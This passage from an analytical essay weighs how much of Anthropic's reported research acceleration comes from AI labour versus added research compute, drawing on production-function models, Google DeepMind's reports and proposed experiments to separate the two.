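Taken literally, the 12-fold figure would mean that research effort rose about 2.6-fold with a *ρ* of −0.4, 3.5-fold with a *ρ* of zero, and 5.3-fold with a *ρ* of 0.61. The 5.3-fold rise is hard to reconcile with a doubling of progress, but only if staff judged their own speed correctly and research compute stayed on its earlier trend.

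### Did Anthropic buy more research compute too?

Research compute may well have departed from its earlier trend, since METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments when its researchers become more productive.

Suppose a company buys chips for experiments until the last one is worth what it costs, and AI then makes its researchers ten times as productive. An extra chip is now worth more than before, because the researchers have more ideas to test. If the price of chips and the value of research effort stay the same, the company keeps buying until it has ten times the research compute, which restores its old ratio of labour to compute. This holds for any production function with constant returns to scale, so it doesn't depend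 on *ρ*.

Tadepalli then applies Greenblatt's function, which has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. When both inputs grow tenfold, research speeds up tenfold, and on a logarithmic scale labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that by this method 44% of Anthropic's total acceleration comes from AI, 36% from research compute, and 20% from neither.

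The split depends heavily on the exponents. In Epoch AI's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill use OpenAI's spending to estimate compute's exponent at about 0.67. With that value, AI's share would fall to about 26%. A share close to METR's 80% would require a labour exponent of 0.9 or more, which Tadepalli considers implausible.

Remarks by Anthropic's staff suggest that they needed the extra compute. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Another said that researchers were no longer short of code, only of ideas and compute.

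Tadepalli's estimate assumes that the next chip always costs the same, which is probably false. A company in a hurry may have to pay more for chips, or take them from training and paying customers. But the cost would have to rise steeply to change the conclusion. AI's share of the joint gain from AI and compute reaches 80% only if the cost of the next chip rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. Even then, if 20% of the whole acceleration came from neither AI nor compute, AI would account for only about 64% of it.

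Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips to experiments. AI would get 80% of the joint gain only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because dividing up compute is one of the main decisions a leading company makes. Diminishing returns to extra research effort may be a stronger reason for a smaller adjustment. If extra experiments partly duplicate one another, the company would stop buying chips before research compute had risen tenfold.

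Tadepalli had no figures for Anthropic's research compute, so all of this is an inference from incentives. Anthropic could supply the figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. One snapshot can't settle the question, but Tadepalli's explanation would fail if a series of them showed that research compute grew no faster after October 2025 than before.

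### Why is it hard to credit either input?

Even complete figures would not settle how much credit each input deserves. The more strongly two inputs complement each other, the more each one's share depends on the order in which we count them. Suppose AI multiplies labour by ten and the company multiplies research compute by ten, so that research effort rises tenfold. We could credit AI with the gain it would have produced without the extra chips, and compute with the rest. Or we could count the gain from the chips alone first and credit the remainder to AI. The table shows both calculations, with a weight of 0.55 on labour and shares measured on a logarithmic scale.

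| *ρ* | Gain from AI alone | Gain from compute alone | AI's share if we count AI first | AI's share if we count compute first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 5.1-fold | 4.2-fold | 70% | 38% |
| 0 | 3.5-fold | 2.8-fold | 55% | 55% |
| −0.4 | 2.7-fold | 2.2-fold | 44% | 66% |
| −1 | 2.0-fold | 1.7-fold | 30% | 77% |

Each input's measured contribution depends on which we count first, except under the Cobb-Douglas function. With a *ρ* of −0.4, AI alone raises research effort 2.7-fold, and adding the chips raises it a further 3.7-fold, so compute seems to matter more. If we count the chips first, they raise research effort only 2.2-fold, and AI raises it a further 4.5-fold. If the inputs were perfect complements, neither would raise research effort alone, so we would attribute the whole increase to whichever we counted second.

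A third way of counting is to ask what would have happened if AI had never improved. The company would then have had no reason to buy the extra chips, so the whole tenfold gain is attributed to AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have reasoned this way. If so, that would explain why METR reports 80% and Tadepalli 44%, even if they agree about everything that happened at Anthropic.

The gain from AI alone is the useful figure for a government considering limits on research compute. If *ρ* is −0.4, a cap that stopped the company from buying more chips would have cut the gain from tenfold to 2.7-fold. Tadepalli therefore thinks the argument favours rules that restrict research compute, such as the caps the AI Futures Project has proposed.

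Another explanation attributes much less of Anthropic's acceleration to AI labour. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer responded to METR's report by pointing out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. This coincided with the first reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in this way until late 2025, so its acceleration might be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year later.

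This fits METR's view that other factors mattered a good deal in late 2025. It would also explain why the increase looks much smaller when METR includes all developers. But METR thought AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Its reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't properly weigh the two accounts.

### Why did Google DeepMind see no speed-up?

Google DeepMind describes its own research quite differently. In October 2026 it published *Gemini 4 Argon*, the safety and security report on its new model. According to Decrypt's article that month, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

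AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much. About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. If researchers spend half their time coding and need code and other work in fixed proportions, making coding instantaneous would only double their productivity. With Greenblatt's function and no extra compute, research would go about 46% faster. If better algorithms supply half of the growth in capability, total progress would be about 23% faster. An increase that small would be easy to miss in an index based on a handful of models, so AI labour may have sped up progress even though Google DeepMind's trend is steady.

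Google DeepMind's explanation for its above-trend model also has the same problem with assigning credit as METR's estimate. If AI had given researchers more ideas to test and the company had bought chips to test them, it could truthfully name either one as the cause. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, later put more emphasis on AI. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible, but together they are weak evidence for either side.

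### What can developers with few chips show?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both been adding chips. Developers who can't get enough compute would be a more natural place to learn how well labour makes up for the shortage. Chinese companies seem a good test because the United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. If they kept pace with far fewer chips, we might conclude that their researchers had replaced the missing compute.

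We can't tell from a short, steady lag whether labour replaced compute, because a developer can also keep pace by copying. Suppose two companies start level and have the same staff, but one has a tenth of the other's research compute. In the Cobb-Douglas case with an *α* of 0.5, the smaller company produces 32% as much research effort. If the leader's software improves threefold a year and the follower works in isolation at 32% of that pace, the follower will be about two years behind after three years. With ten times the staff, it would stay level. But a follower with no extra staff that copies every discovery six months late stays six months behind, whatever the value of *ρ*.

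Developers copy each other in several ways. They learn from published research which ideas worked, so they can skip the experiments that failed. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This gives them some of the benefit of the stronger model's data and training without revealing how its developer achieved it. Employees also take what they know to new jobs.

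Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took a larger share of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and MiniMax than at OpenAI. This is a small hint that Z.ai and MiniMax let others do some of their experiments, but companies with less compute to spare after training a model would show the same pattern.

Ideas from outside a company also complicate economists' estimates. Ho and Whitfill tried to estimate how much software progress a given amount of research produces at OpenAI, but could not properly count what the company had learned from others. For example, the transformer's residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network, owe much to work on computer vision. Adding academic researchers and their compute to the total would probably make research inputs grow more slowly, which would raise the estimated return on research. But many academic ideas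 may be of little use to OpenAI, because nobody knows whether they work at the scale of its models.

Tracing where discoveries first appear would be more informative. Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether software progress comes mostly from laboratories with plenty of compute, or repeatedly from the same researchers. If leading companies often adopted ideas from developers with few chips, that would show that people can find valuable ideas without much compute. The reverse pattern would be harder to interpret, because strong researchers tend to join laboratories with plenty of compute. Those laboratories might therefore make most of the discoveries even if compute mattered little.

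### Which experiments would separate labour from compute?

Random assignment would avoid this problem, so Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random compute budgets and measuring how much software innovation each group achieves.

Changing only compute budgets would show how much compute matters, but a stronger test would also change labour, as in the experiment that Cunningham and colleagues want. Suppose one group of teams gets the usual resources and another gets a tenth of the compute and ten times the AI researchers. With an *α* of 0.5, the second group would produce 3.5 times as much research effort as the first if *ρ* is 0.61, the same amount if *ρ* is zero, and 39% as much if *ρ* is −0.4. A modest number of teams would be enough to detect those differences. A third group with a tenth of the compute and no extra labour would help to estimate *α*, which also affects the comparison.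 The result would still describe only small teams working for a few weeks or months, which might not have time to develop methods suited to their new mix of inputs.

METR has piloted a similar design that varied the AI model instead of the compute budget. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those randomly assigned Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those assigned the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

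The pilot shows that researchers can measure the value of better AI labour on a fixed task. To measure substitution, METR would also have to limit the number of test runs and choose other kinds of task. Making code run faster is one of the easiest ways to replace chips with labour, so a result from that task alone would overstate how easily labour can replace compute in research as a whole.

Ho and Whitfill also want experiments on whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a laboratory can save most of its research compute by testing ideas on small models. Gundlach's team has run some of these experiments with the transformer and the LSTM, though only on very small models. Testing a method at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it.

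They also propose measuring how much software progress comes from better data. In the simplest version, an experimenter would train four models, one for each combination of an old or new algorithm with an old or new dataset. Epoch AI thinks that data quality may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. If so, the effect on *ρ* would depend on how developers improve data. Writing problems and checking answers takes mostly labour, which AI systems could supply in bulk. But generating synthetic data and training models to find out which data helped both take chips.
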